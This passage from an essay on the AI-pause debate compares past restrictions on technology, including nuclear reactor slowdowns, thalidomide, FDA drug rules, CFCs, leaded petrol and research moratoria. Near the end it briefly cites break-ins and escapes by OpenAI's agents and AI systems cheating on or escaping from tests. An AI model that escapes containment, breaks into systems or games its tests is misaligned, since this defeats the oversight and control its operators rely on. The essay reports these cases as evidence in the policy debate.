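The last row follows Klement's investment newsletter article, *Chernobyl killed 4 million people*, which divides the 318 million life-years lost by a life expectancy of 80. This would be right only if every victim had died at birth. The method makes the estimate by Makarin and colleagues look smaller than Lang's, but their estimate is larger under any realistic assumption about age at death.

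The gap is wider than the table suggests, because Lang assumes far more missing electricity. If the shortfall grew evenly to 389 reactors over 38 years, the missing electricity comes to about 49,000 TWh. At Lang's own high death rate, this would mean 2.9 million deaths. Those people would have had to die an average of 108 years early to lose 318 million life years. So even someone who accepts all 389 missing reactors shouldn't use the 318 million figure.

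### What happened when reactors closed

Phase-outs give much firmer estimates than these extrapolations. Germany closed eight of its seventeen reactors within months of the Fukushima accident and two more by the end of 2017. The government acted because of public fear, not because the economics of the plants had changed.

In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020) trained a statistical model on hourly German electricity data to predict each power station's output from demand, fuel prices and the weather. They then ran it with and without the closed reactors. Germany lost 53.2 TWh of nuclear electricity a year. Hard coal replaced 28.5 TWh of this, imports 10.2 and gas 8.3, and most of the rest came from lignite, a dirtier form of coal. Wholesale prices rose by about 4 percent.

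Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha first estimated that the extra pollution killed more than 1,100 people a year. They put the total loss at about $12 billion a year, including $8.7 billion for the deaths and $1.8 billion for the effect on the climate. As a check, they used readings from air quality monitors near the power stations to estimate deaths among people living within 20 kilometres. That gave about 540 deaths a year, valued at $4.3 billion. Their final version, published under the same title in 2022, put the total loss at €3 billion to €8 billion a year.

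The main assumption is that Germany would have built the same amount of wind and solar power without the closures. If the closures led it to build more, the true loss was smaller.

The German result works out at about 21 deaths for each TWh of lost nuclear power. At Lang's rate of 60 deaths per TWh, the toll would have been almost 3,200 deaths a year. Part of the difference is that German coal plants have better filters than most and some of the replacement power didn't come from coal. Both are also true of many other countries that have fewer reactors than they could have had.

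WePlanet (2026), a pro-nuclear campaign group, estimates a much higher 24,000 deaths from all seventeen German closures. It assumes that coal supplied 98 percent of the replacement power until 2023, while Jarvis and colleagues found that coal supplied about two-thirds. Applying their rate of deaths per TWh to the 800 TWh in WePlanet's estimate would give about 16,500 deaths. A 2025 preprint, *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg*, also covers all seventeen reactors and finds that closing them increased carbon emissions.

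In Japan, some of the harm came from higher electricity prices. Jarvis and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi, who found that prices rose after Japan shut its reactors. People used less electricity, including for heating, and more of them died in very cold weather. Neidell and colleagues estimated at least 1,280 extra deaths in 21 large cities between 2011 and 2014. Deaths from air pollution would be additional, so an estimate that counts only deaths from coal smoke misses these.

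### Deaths from accidents

Building fewer reactors caused these losses, but it also prevented accidents. Nobody can show that the Three Mile Island accident killed anyone. At Chernobyl, the explosion and acute radiation sickness killed about 30 people within a few months. In 2005 the Chernobyl Forum, a group of United Nations agencies and governments, projected up to 4,000 eventual deaths among the people most exposed. Estimates that also include very small doses across Europe range from 16,000 to 60,000 deaths, but it isn't clear how dangerous such doses are.

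The Japanese government has attributed one death to radiation from Fukushima. Officials link more than 2,000 deaths to the evacuation, many of them old people moved out of hospitals and care homes.

Reactors have produced roughly 100,000 TWh since the 1950s. Even with the highest of these figures for Chernobyl, accidents have caused about 0.6 deaths per TWh, compared with 21 to 29 for the coal and gas that replace nuclear power. Counting accidents at this rate would therefore hardly change the estimate of lives lost by building fewer plants.

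Nuclear accidents do far more damage in other ways. Makarin and colleagues put the cost of the Chernobyl clean-up at $68 billion, and more than 500,000 people worked on it. Belarus was still spending 22 percent of its national budget on dealing with the consequences in 1991. The British government restricted sales from almost 10,000 farms, some until 2012.

Jarvis and colleagues cite estimates that the Fukushima accident will cost between $330 billion and $750 billion over forty years. If closing Germany's reactors cost only €3 billion a year, the bottom of the published range, it would be worth it if it prevented a $750 billion accident about once every 230 years. The world has had two accidents on this scale in about 20,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). At that rate, nine reactors would have one about every 1,100 years. A meltdown near a big German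 city might cost more than Fukushima, but it would have to cost about five times the highest Fukushima estimate to justify the closures.

The usual estimates in the literature are lower still. The American Council on Science and Health (ACSH), a group that often defends industry against health fears, summarises those cited in the German study. The combined cost of accidents and waste storage ranges from $1.12 to $4.50 per megawatt-hour, or about $200 million a year for the electricity Germany lost.

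### Why construction stalled

People who blame regulation for these deaths also have to show that it made utilities stop building. American costs did rise steeply. According to Weibezahn and colleagues, who are sceptical about new nuclear plants, projects begun in the late 1960s took seven years on average, and those begun in the late 1970s took more than twelve. The cost before interest more than quadrupled in real terms, from $1,064 to $4,747 per kilowatt. Utilities cancelled more than 100 planned reactors between 1972 and 1984.

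Regulation was partly responsible. Makarin and colleagues cite research by Lovering's group that found licensing, regulatory delays and compulsory changes to existing designs contributed significantly to rising costs. Routine fees and paperwork matter much less. Makarin and colleagues also quote an estimate that regulation costs the average American plant $60 million a year, or only about half a cent per kilowatt-hour.

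*The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020) found that American states with more environmentalist politics had higher construction costs for nuclear plants but not for coal plants. Builders of both had to pay for steel, labour and loans, so something specific to nuclear power must have raised its costs in those states. Local opposition is a plausible cause.

Engineers have found other causes. Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues (2020) found that over half of the increase in the cost of American plants built between 1976 and 1987 came from things other than the reactor hardware, such as supervising the workers. Safety rules explained only part of the later rise in the cost of containment buildings, the thick shells around reactors. Stricter rules can also mean more supervision, so these findings don't fully separate the effects of regulation from those of bad management.

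Interest rates are just as hard to separate. A utility borrows throughout construction and earns nothing until the plant opens. If it spends the same amount at the end of each of $T$ years and borrows at a rate $r$, its debt on completion is

$$\frac{(1+r)^T - 1}{rT}$$

times what it spent on the plant.

| Construction time | Debt at 3% interest | Debt at 8% interest |
|---|---|---|
| 7 years | 1.09 | 1.27 |
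| 12 years | 1.18 | 1.58 |

The interest rates in this example are invented, but real rates did rise sharply around 1980. Delay alone would add 9 percent of the construction budget to the debt, higher interest alone would add 18 percent, and both together would add 49 percent. The remaining 22 percent arises only when both happen, so an analyst could reasonably attribute it to either the regulators or the central bank.

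Growth in demand also slowed. American electricity use grew by about 7 percent a year until 1973, so utilities needed twice as many power stations every ten years. Growth then fell to between 2 and 3 percent, at which rate demand doubles in about 28 years. Utilities no longer needed many of the reactors they cancelled, at any price. This affects the death estimates too, because cancelling a reactor caused no extra smoke if the utility didn't need a coal plant in its place.

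Gas became a serious competitor to nuclear power at around the time of the Chernobyl accident, which makes their effects on nuclear construction hard to separate. Oil prices collapsed early in 1986, and gas became cheaper too. The next year, Congress repealed a law that had restricted the use of gas in new power stations. A gas plant takes about two years to build, so a utility unsure about future demand could wait until demand was clearer before building one.

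France had a supportive government, a single state-owned utility and standard designs, and built reactors in about six years. Nuclear power's share of French electricity rose from under 10 percent in 1973 to more than 65 percent in 1990. French costs still rose by 28 percent with each doubling of world capacity, according to Lang. American costs rose much faster, which suggests that rules and organisation matter a great deal, but the French rise suggests that some of the American increase would have happened anyway. France then stopped ordering reactors largely because it had enough of them, so a trend line that continues the growth of the 1980s would show more nuclear power than the country could use.

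Coal and oil companies may have increased political opposition to nuclear power. Makarin and colleagues found that these companies' political donations rose by about 40 percent, relative to those of other firms, in the election cycle of the Chernobyl accident. Members of Congress who received more of this money became more likely to vote against nuclear power, but only after the accident. In Britain, members of parliament sponsored by miners' unions began giving many more speeches against nuclear energy, while those sponsored by other unions didn't. This is good evidence that rivals exploited the fear, but we can't tell from it how many reactors they stopped.

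There is little statistical evidence on the effects of the accidents themselves. *Measuring the Impacts of Nuclear Accidents on Energy Policy* (2016) could cite only a handful of studies, one of which found that countries were more likely to build reactors as their economies developed. Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* (2016) describes Chernobyl as just one factor in nuclear power's decline, which fits the timing of the American orders.

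Nobody has produced a convincing figure for how much of the stall regulation and fear caused. A shortfall of 49,000 TWh, at 21 to 29 deaths per TWh, means about 1.0 to 1.4 million deaths, so each tenth of the shortfall caused by regulation and fear would mean 100,000 to 140,000 deaths. If they caused a third of it, the toll would be more than 300,000. That would be a terrible result for rules meant to protect people, but it is less than a tenth of Lang's higher estimate. The 49,000 TWh figure may also be too high, because it ignores the slowdown in demand.

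The loss from each reactor that wasn't built should now be shrinking, because the alternatives have become cleaner. Someone who decides against a reactor today isn't necessarily choosing coal. Solar power was far too expensive to replace coal in 1990, but Weibezahn and colleagues quote costs of $38 to $78 per megawatt-hour for new solar farms, compared with $141 to $220 for new nuclear plants. These figures leave out the cost of supplying electricity when the sun isn't shining.

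### Older reactors

The slowdown may also have made the remaining nuclear plants more dangerous. Utilities that couldn't replace their old reactors kept running them, often past their planned retirement dates. By 2024 the world's reactors were on average 32 years old.

Makarin and colleagues used a list of nuclear accidents and incidents between 1950 and 2014 to estimate how risk depends on a reactor's age and generation. Older reactors and earlier designs had more accidents and incidents. After Chernobyl, governments outside the democracies kept building reactors, and the average reactor in a democracy became almost four years older relative to those elsewhere. Its predicted risk rose by about 27 percent of the overall average. That increase is predicted from age and design, and the risk is mostly of events much smaller than a meltdown.

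The famous accidents don't fit the pattern neatly. The reactor at Three Mile Island had been in commercial service for three months, and the one at Chernobyl was little more than two years old. The reactors that melted down at Fukushima were 35 to 40 years old, but they failed because a tsunami cut off their power. Design probably matters more than age. Engineers calculate that core damage is 17 to 300 times less likely in the newest types than in the generation before. But such calculations have been too optimistic in the past. Engineers estimated that the older generation would have about one core-damage event per 100,000 reactor-years, and the world has had three meltdown accidents in about 20,000 reactor-years.

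Whether building more reactors would have prevented accidents depends on what the new ones replaced. Suppose 400 new reactors, each a tenth as likely to have an accident as an old one, had joined the 400 old ones. The expected number of accidents would have risen by 10 percent. If they had replaced the old ones instead, it would have fallen by 90 percent, but they wouldn't have replaced any coal. The estimates of deaths from air pollution assume that every reactor that wasn't built would have replaced coal or gas, so the full benefit of retiring old reactors can't be added to those estimates.

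## What slowing or restricting a technology has gained

The gains from a successful restriction are harder to measure than the losses from delayed crops or unbuilt reactors, because the disasters it prevented never happened.

Prevented disasters are especially hard to count when they are rare. Suppose a technology has a 1 percent chance each year of causing a catastrophe, and governments ban it for 30 years. The ban has a 26 percent chance ($1 - 0.99^{30}$) of preventing at least one catastrophe. It will probably prevent none, but it could still be a sensible precaution. This is one reason nobody has a good figure for the safety gained by building fewer reactors.

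Researchers have measured the gains in a few cases where they could make comparisons with other countries or knew how much harm a given exposure does.

### Thalidomide

The West German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957, and doctors soon gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. More than 10,000 children were born with severe malformations, according to Vargesson (2015), in *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis*, and up to 40 percent of the worst affected babies died. Companies sold the drug in 46 countries, but about 5,000 of the children were West German, according to *The Duogynon controversy and ignorance production in post-thalidomide West Germany*. Frances Kelsey of the FDA held up the application in the United States, and Discover's *The Heroine of the FDA* gives an estimate of 17 affected children there.

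If Kelsey had let thalidomide through, it might have harmed anywhere from several hundred to a few thousand more American children. The American company Merrell applied in September 1960, and under the law of the time an application took effect after 60 days unless the agency objected. The drug would then have been on sale in the United States for about a year before Grünenthal withdrew it in Germany. Thalidomide harmed about 1,250 West German children per year of sales, and American women had more than four times as many babies, so at the same rate a year of American sales would have harmed about 5,500 children. That figure is probably too high, because West Germans took the drug unusually often and new drugs take time to become widely used.

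Kelsey's delay stopped sales of thalidomide but not free samples. Merrell had given the drug to more than 1,200 American doctors for what it called clinical trials, and it warned only 37 of them when the news came from Germany, as Scientific American's *Where Did All the Thalidomide Pills Distributed in the U.S. Go?* recounts. About 20,000 American patients took the drug, according to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*.

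The delay probably did patients little harm, because they could take older sedatives. Those sedatives were more dangerous in an overdose, so the delay may have led to some deaths, but nobody seems to have counted them.

It is less clear that stricter rules would have caught thalidomide. The Cato Institute (2024) argues that the FDA might well have approved it eventually, and quotes two drug researchers who think even the tougher law Congress passed in 1962 wouldn't have kept it out. That is plausible, since mice, the usual test animals, are less sensitive to thalidomide than people. Kelsey's delay probably did more to protect American children than any test the law required.

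### What the 1962 law cost

The new law required companies to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe. The FDA approved an average of 50 innovative drugs a year in 1955–60 but only 17 a year in 1965–70, according to an older Cato Institute article. By 1976 a new drug cost about $24 million to develop, 10 to 20 times as much as in the early 1960s.

In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman compared what patients gained from the law by avoiding useless drugs with what they lost because good drugs never reached them, as the Becker Friedman Institute explains. According to Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), he found that the law had halved the number of new drugs without reducing the share that didn't work, and that the net loss was $300 million to $400 million a year. Healthcare Economist quotes his comparison of the loss to a tax of 5 to 10 percent on all prescriptions.

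Peltzman probably blamed the law for too much of the decline. The number of new drugs had started to fall before 1962, and it fell in Britain too, where companies didn't have to prove that their drugs worked until the early 1970s. His finding about useless drugs is even more doubtful. It relied partly on the idea that doctors stop prescribing drugs that don't work, but many patients get better anyway, so doctors can't easily tell which drugs work. When the FDA had experts review more than 3,000 drugs approved before the law, it eventually judged about 30 percent of them ineffective.

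Even if Peltzman's figure is right, preventing a single disaster could make up for many years of the loss. That loss is about $2.5 billion to $3 billion a year in today's money, equivalent to 250 to 300 deaths at $10 million each. If we value the harm to a thalidomide child at the same $10 million, the law would break even by preventing one disaster affecting 5,000 children every 17 to 20 years, but nobody knows whether it has done so.

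Other critics compared the United States with Britain. The pharmacologist William Wardell, who made the term "drug lag" famous, estimated in the 1970s that the British heart drug practolol could save 10,000 American lives a year. Its maker withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s because it had badly damaged some patients' eyes. Similar drugs did save lives after heart attacks, and Americans got several of them years later than the British. American caution was therefore probably a mistake for this type of drug as a whole, but it protected Americans from practolol.

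### When reviews got faster

In 1992, drug companies began paying fees for quicker reviews, which let economists study the effects of faster regulation. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, estimated that patients gained 140,000 to 310,000 life years by getting new drugs sooner and lost at most about 56,000 to unsafe drugs. They considered the loss figure an extreme upper limit because they had attributed every later safety withdrawal to the faster reviews and assumed that none of the withdrawn drugs had helped anyone. Philipson and Sun made the same comparison in dollars, estimating a gain of $18 billion to $31 billion and a safety loss of at most $5.6 billion to $16.6 billion.

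The upper limit was probably much too low, because the count of people harmed came from voluntary reports to the FDA, which miss most side effects. One of the withdrawn drugs was Vioxx, a painkiller that Merck sold from 1999 to 2004. FDA safety officer David Graham and colleagues estimated in 2005 that it had caused 88,000 to 140,000 cases of serious heart disease in the United States. Senior FDA officials disputed the figures. If 44 percent of the cases were fatal, as Graham's group assumed, and each person who died lost about 16 years of life, then between 630,000 and 1 million life years were lost to Vioxx alone, at least twice the total estimated gain from faster reviews.

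But the faster reviews weren't responsible for all the harm from Vioxx, since the FDA would probably have approved it anyway. If approval had taken a year longer and Merck had still withdrawn the drug in 2004, Vioxx would have been on sale for about a fifth less time, which would have saved roughly 125,000 to 200,000 life years. If the danger had also been discovered a year later, the delay would have saved nobody. Whether faster reviews did more good than harm depends largely on this one drug, so we can't tell, even though researchers have studied the question closely and have data on millions of patients.

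Regulators can slow some reviews without slowing all of them. Casey Mulligan's *Peltzman Revisited* (2023), which Tabarrok discusses in a post of the same name, found that the accelerated approval of COVID vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits. Delaying a vaccine during a pandemic does far more harm than delaying another painkiller, so it makes sense to vary the standard.

### How strict a trial should be

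In a typical drug trial, the FDA accepts a 2.5 percent chance of approving a drug that doesn't work, but the best threshold depends on the disease.

Suppose companies test 200 drugs, of which 100 work. Trial scores average 0 for the useless drugs and 3 for the drugs that work, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. The regulator approves every drug that scores above a cut-off. The usual 2.5 percent threshold sets the cut-off at 1.96, so the regulator approves two or three useless drugs and rejects about 15 good ones.

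In a hypothetical example, each good drug rejected for a deadly disease leads to 1,000 deaths, and each useless drug approved causes 100 deaths through side effects. For a mild disease, each good drug rejected leads to 100 deaths, and each useless drug approved causes 1,000.

| Chance of approving a useless drug | Chance of rejecting a good drug | Deaths, deadly disease | Deaths, mild disease |
|---|---|---|---|
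| 1.2% | 23% | 23,300 | 3,500 |
| 2.5% | 15% | 15,200 | 4,000 |
| 23% | 1.2% | 3,500 | 23,300 |

The strictest rule is best for the mild disease and worst for the deadly one. Let $r$ be the harm of rejecting a good drug divided by the harm of approving a useless one, and $d$ the average score of a drug that works. When half the drugs work, the best cut-off is

$$\lambda = \frac{d}{2} - \frac{\ln r}{d}$$

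With $d = 3$, this is 0.73 for the deadly disease, where $r$ is 10, and 2.27 for the mild one, where $r$ is 0.1.

Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, did this with American health data. They rated each disease's severity from 0 to 1, based on the deaths and disability it causes, and rated the side effects of medical treatment 0.07. Pancreatic cancer scored 0.71 and prostate cancer 0.05. They also let trial size vary, since a larger trial is more accurate but makes everyone wait longer.

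The best threshold was 27.9 percent for pancreatic cancer and 1.2 percent for prostate cancer. Of the 25 deadly diseases studied, the best threshold was looser than 2.5 percent for 20 and stricter for five, including diabetes and breast cancer. The final version, published under the same title (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat 2019), gave ranges of 23.9 to 27.8 percent for pancreatic cancer and 1.2 to 1.5 percent for prostate cancer.

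These results support the view that the FDA is too cautious about fatal diseases, but they depend on the assumption that half of all drugs in trials work, however strict the rules are. If a useless drug had a 28 percent chance of approval, companies would probably test more useless drugs, and the best threshold would then be stricter. The model also uses an average figure for side effects, which leaves out the possibility of a disaster like thalidomide.

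If approving the wrong thing would be a catastrophe, say 1,000 times as bad as rejecting something good, the best rule under the same formula rejects 79 percent of the good drugs in the example. With four times as many patients in the trial, the best rule would reject only 3 percent of them and would also approve fewer useless drugs. So when a wrong approval is far worse than a wrong rejection, regulators need to be strict, but better tests can save most of the good things that strict rules would otherwise reject.

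### The ozone agreement

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. In 1985 British scientists reported a severe loss of ozone over Antarctica, and two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol. At first it only required rich countries to halve their CFC use by the end of the century. Governments tightened it several times as the evidence grew, and rich countries had almost stopped making CFCs by 1996.

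The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in 2020 that the Montreal Protocol will prevent 443 million cases of skin cancer and 2.3 million skin cancer deaths among Americans born between 1890 and 2100. Only about one in 190 of those cases would have been fatal, because most skin cancers are easy to treat. Dutch researchers estimated in 2013 that the agreement would prevent about 2 million cases a year worldwide by 2030.

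The EPA compared the agreement with a world that never controlled these chemicals. A 2009 simulation by Paul Newman of NASA and colleagues shows how extreme that world could become. In it, production grows by 3 percent a year, reaching ten times its starting level after 78 years. By 2065, two-thirds of the world's ozone is gone, and someone in a city such as Washington can get sunburnt in about five minutes.

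Before then, governments would surely have seen the damage and cut CFCs, and people would have stayed out of the sun. A fairer comparison might be with an agreement reached ten or twenty years later, which would make the gain much smaller than 443 million cases. But CFCs stay in the atmosphere for decades, so even a late ban would have left people exposed to the extra ultraviolet light for much of their lives. The gain is still very large, and the estimate is based on well-understood chemistry, unlike the estimates for most restrictions.

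### Leaded petrol

American companies began adding lead to petrol in 1923 to make engines run smoothly. The next year five workers died of lead poisoning at a refinery in New Jersey. The companies stopped selling leaded petrol for about a year, until a government committee found no good reason for a ban. The committee asked for further research, but for decades the industry paid for most of it.

The EPA began to reduce lead in petrol in the 1970s, partly because lead ruined the catalytic converters that carmakers were fitting to clean exhaust. In 1985 the agency estimated that removing about nine-tenths of the remaining lead would cost $600 million in 1986. It put the benefits at $1.9 billion, or almost $8 billion if lead also raised adults' blood pressure. Between the late 1970s and about 1990, the average level of lead in Americans' blood fell by more than three-quarters.

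Waiting half a century to restrict leaded petrol did enormous harm. Michael McFarland, Matt Hauer and Aaron Reuben estimated in 2022 that childhood exposure to lead had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by a total of 824 million points, or 2.6 points per person. Some of that lead came from paint and pipes, and the estimate of its effect on IQ comes from studies of children that can't fully separate the effects of lead from those of poverty. Still, even half that loss would far outweigh the benefit of smoother engines, especially as chemists in the 1920s knew that alcohol could do much the same job. In 2021, Algeria became the last country to stop selling leaded petrol for cars.

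### How many alarms were false?

In *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (2007), Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner tested the claim that precaution usually turns out to be a mistake. They searched the literature for regulatory false alarms and asked people in universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks for examples. They collected 88 cases, most from a few books and reports that criticise excessive regulation.

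In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter in the European Environment Agency's *Lessons from health hazards*, Hansen and Tickner classified only four of 88 cases as genuine false alarms. They counted a case as one only if regulators had acted on a suspected risk and scientists were at least 67 percent confident that the risk wasn't real. The chapter lists how they classified each case.

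| Classification | Cases | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain, the ozone layer, DDT |
| Still uncertain | 32 | Mobile phones, genetically modified organisms |
| No regulator acted | 11 | The measles, mumps and rubella vaccine |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk raised another | 6 | Nitrites in meat |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 | Saccharin, food irradiation, swine flu, corn blight |

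Only two of the four cases were restrictions on technology: the warning labels on saccharin, an artificial sweetener, and the FDA's refusal for about twenty years to approve new uses of radiation to kill germs in food. The other two were responses to expected outbreaks of disease. In 1976 the US government vaccinated 40 million people against a swine flu epidemic that never came, and the vaccine appeared to cause a rare nerve disease. In 1971 officials encouraged farmers to plant more maize because they expected a maize disease to return.

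In *Regulatory False Positives* (2007), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox objects that the review's criteria could label a risk "real" when nobody had shown any harm. For example, the review sometimes treated a regulator's deliberately cautious assumption as fact. The list supports this objection because it counts monosodium glutamate, a flavouring that most food scientists consider safe in normal amounts, as a real risk.

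The definition also makes a false alarm very hard to prove. When Hansen and Tickner wrote, the World Health Organization's cancer agency had classified only one substance as probably not causing cancer, so a harmless product can stay under "still uncertain" for decades. In 2024, a review commissioned by the WHO found that mobile phones probably don't cause brain cancer. At least one of the 32 therefore now looks much more like a false alarm, though few governments restricted the phones.

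If we leave out the 24 cases in the three middle categories, between 44 and 94 percent of the remaining 64 alarms were justified, depending on how many of the uncertain risks turn out to be real. Even 44 percent is surprisingly high for a list that consists largely of critics' favourite examples. Still, a real risk doesn't automatically justify a restriction. DDT, for example, harms wildlife but also kills the mosquitoes that spread malaria.

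The review also counts every case equally. If slowing nuclear power led to hundreds of thousands of deaths, that one mistake would outweigh many sensible rules about food additives. Hansen and Tickner exclude nuclear power partly because cost and waste also worried people, and partly because no American law formally banned new reactors. Both points are true, but they don't show that the United States was right to build so few reactors. The review classes engineered crops as uncertain, although most scientific bodies now consider the approved ones as safe to eat as other crops.

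The review shows that many of the best-known stories about foolish regulation are wrong or unproven, which weakens Hanson's claim that people who try to block change are usually mistaken. But its figure of 4 out of 88 may not be the usual rate of false alarms.

### What the successes had in common

People remember thalidomide, CFCs and leaded petrol because restricting them worked, so citing them involves the same selection bias as citing the crops and reactors that opponents of a pause choose. These cases still help explain why some restrictions do a lot of good while giving up little.

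| Case | Measured harm | Substitute | What regulators restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thalidomide | Nerve damage, then birth defects abroad | Older sedatives | One drug |
| CFCs | Loss of ozone | Other sprays and coolants | A small group of chemicals |
| Leaded petrol | Lead in people's blood | Unleaded petrol | One additive |

Measuring the harm makes a false alarm less likely, and having a substitute makes one less damaging. Hansen and Tickner think the long delay to food irradiation did little damage because food companies could improve hygiene instead. Nuclear power also had a substitute, but it was usually coal, which was more dangerous. Restricting a narrow target also limits what people lose. Europe's rules for engineered crops instead covered a whole way of breeding plants, including crops that nobody had found harmful.

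Frontier AI meets these conditions only in part. People have measured some harm, such as the break-ins by OpenAI's agents, but nothing close to the catastrophe that supporters of a pause fear. Supporters can reasonably reply that waiting to measure an extinction would be absurd. Governments also agreed to limit CFCs before anyone had counted the extra skin cancers. But scientists could measure the loss of ozone, and doctors already knew that ultraviolet light causes cancer. Researchers can measure how often an AI cheats or escapes from a test, but they don't agree on how much this raises the chance of disaster. Finding that out would help the case for a pause more than another historical example would.

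The best substitute for a new frontier model is usually the previous one, which would stay in use under most of the proposals. It is a very good substitute during a 90-day wait but a much worse one during a halt of several decades, because it falls further and further behind what people could have had. No existing model can replace a future one that cures diseases today's models can't. But a restriction can also encourage companies to develop substitutes. The chemical company DuPont largely abandoned its search for alternatives to CFCs in the early 1980s, then resumed it when international limits began to look likely. A pause might similarly encourage AI companies to look for safer ways to build powerful models, if they believed that finding them would end the pause.

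A narrow target is the hardest condition to meet. Only a few companies can afford the largest training runs, so a limit on computing power would affect few people at first. But the same model can help a doctor, a programmer and a hacker, and better algorithms would gradually let developers build dangerous models under the limit. Amodei's waiting period has one of the narrowest targets of the current proposals. It restricts only the use of a new model to make future models more capable, so doctors and programmers could still use it.

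## Do temporary halts end?

If a six-month AI pause lasted thirty years, people would forgo far more than they had agreed to, so anyone estimating the losses from a pause has to judge how long it would last. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Matthew Barnett, who fears that a temporary pause would become indefinite, divides past moratoria into two groups. Some ended soon, such as the halts on certain genetic research in 1974 and certain virus research in 2014. Others became bans, and Barnett lists human cloning, embryo gene editing, and above-ground nuclear tests.

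A moratorium can also collapse, as the one on nuclear testing did. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in 1958, but the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961 and the United States followed two weeks later. A separate treaty established the lasting ban in 1963.

### Two research halts that ended

In the early 1970s biochemists learned to join genes from different species, making what is called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford University was working with genes from a virus that causes tumours in animals. A colleague worried that the genes might get into *E. coli*, a laboratory bacterium that also lives in the human gut. Berg held off because he couldn't be certain that his staff were safe.

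In July 1974 Berg and other leading biologists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to stop some experiments until an international conference had assessed the hazards and worked out how to contain them. According to Time's *DOOMSDAY*, the halt covered only the experiments that seemed most dangerous, such as those that would make bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs. Every researcher observed it, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

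The conference met seven months later at Asilomar in California. Most of the roughly 150 scientists there agreed to resume the work under strict guidelines, which the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued in July 1976. The guidelines set a level of laboratory security for each type of experiment, from ordinary good practice to airlocks and protective clothing. Riskier experiments also required weakened bacteria, of which only about one in 100 million could survive outside the laboratory. Congress never passed a law on the subject, but NIH paid for most of the research and could withhold money from anyone who broke the rules.

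Scientists had not proved by 1976 that recombinant DNA was safe, but they had agreed on precautions that seemed good enough for each level of risk. Several years of experiments then showed that the dangers were minimal. This partly answers Barnett's worry that an AI pause would last until companies could prove their systems safe, because a pause can also end with agreed precautions. But AI may be much harder to contain than bacteria, as OpenAI's escaped agents showed.

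Gain-of-function experiments make a virus more deadly or more contagious. In October 2014, the US government stopped new funding for work likely to do this to influenza, SARS or MERS viruses until it had a new policy for such research. *U.S. lifts funding ban on studies that enhance dangerous germs* (Steenhuysen, 2017) reports that the halt followed a series of mistakes with anthrax and bird flu at federal laboratories. It ended on December 19, 2017, when the health department issued a framework for reviewing each project before funding it, according to NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017).

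This halt was never complete, because it applied only to federal money and NIH eventually let 10 of the 21 affected projects continue. Francis Collins, then NIH director, therefore said the new policy wasn't much of a change, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*. Critics of the research were still not convinced that its benefits outweighed its risks.

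The critics got a second halt in May 2025, when President Trump ordered agencies to suspend funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until the White House had written a stricter policy. The White House missed the order's 120-day deadline. In 2023 Barnett correctly counted the earlier pause among those that had ended, but the second halt began only a little over seven years after the first one ended.

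### Europe's halt ended mostly on paper

The governments behind Europe's halt on crop approvals had also made new rules on labelling and tracing a condition for ending it. The EU adopted the rules in 2003, and approvals resumed in May 2004, five years and seven months after they stopped.

But the first crop approved after the halt, a sweet corn, was approved for eating, and European farmers weren't allowed to grow it. Since then the European Commission has approved only one new engineered crop for growing, a potato that makes starch for industry, in 2010. A court annulled that approval three years later, after the manufacturer had stopped selling the potato in Europe. The only engineered crop that European farmers still grow is a maize approved in 1998, before the halt began.

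The governments kept their promise about labels, but many opponents had objections that labels didn't address, such as the power of seed companies. An AI pause could run into the same problem. Safety standards might satisfy people who fear a catastrophe, but they wouldn't satisfy people who support the pause because they expect to lose their jobs.

### Reactors in Italy and Germany

In November 1987, a year and a half after Chernobyl, Italians voted to repeal several laws that had helped the state build nuclear plants. The government then declared a five-year moratorium on new plants, and the last two operating plants closed in 1990. Italy did not restart its nuclear program when the moratorium ended. Hinderstein (2026) writes in *Chernobyl Is Still a Current Event, Forty Years Later* that the accident had "fundamentally delegitimized nuclear energy as a political option" in Italy.

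Italy first tried to return to nuclear power in 2009. Parliament passed a law that gave the government six months to choose sites for four large reactors, which the Italian utility ENEL had agreed to build with the French company EDF, according to Electricity Forum's *Italian senate approves return of nuclear power*. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, the government declared a new moratorium of at least a year, according to World Nuclear News' *Cabinet moves to reverse Italy's anti-nuclear stance*. In a referendum that June, about 94 percent of voters rejected the plan to build new reactors.

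Parliament changed course again on September 23, 2026, when the Senate gave final approval to a return to nuclear power by 81 votes to 51. The government cited rising demand for electricity, climate targets and the insecurity of energy supplies since Russia invaded Ukraine (Zampano, 2026, *40 years after Chernobyl, Italy greenlights a return to nuclear energy*). The law, passed 39 years after the first referendum, gives the government 12 months to write rules on licensing, safety and waste. It doesn't authorise any reactors or choose any sites.

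Italy also has to rebuild much of its former nuclear sector. Tasks under the new law include setting up an independent safety authority, strengthening research and training people in new skills, according to World Nuclear News' *Initiative launched to bolster Italian nuclear supply chain*.

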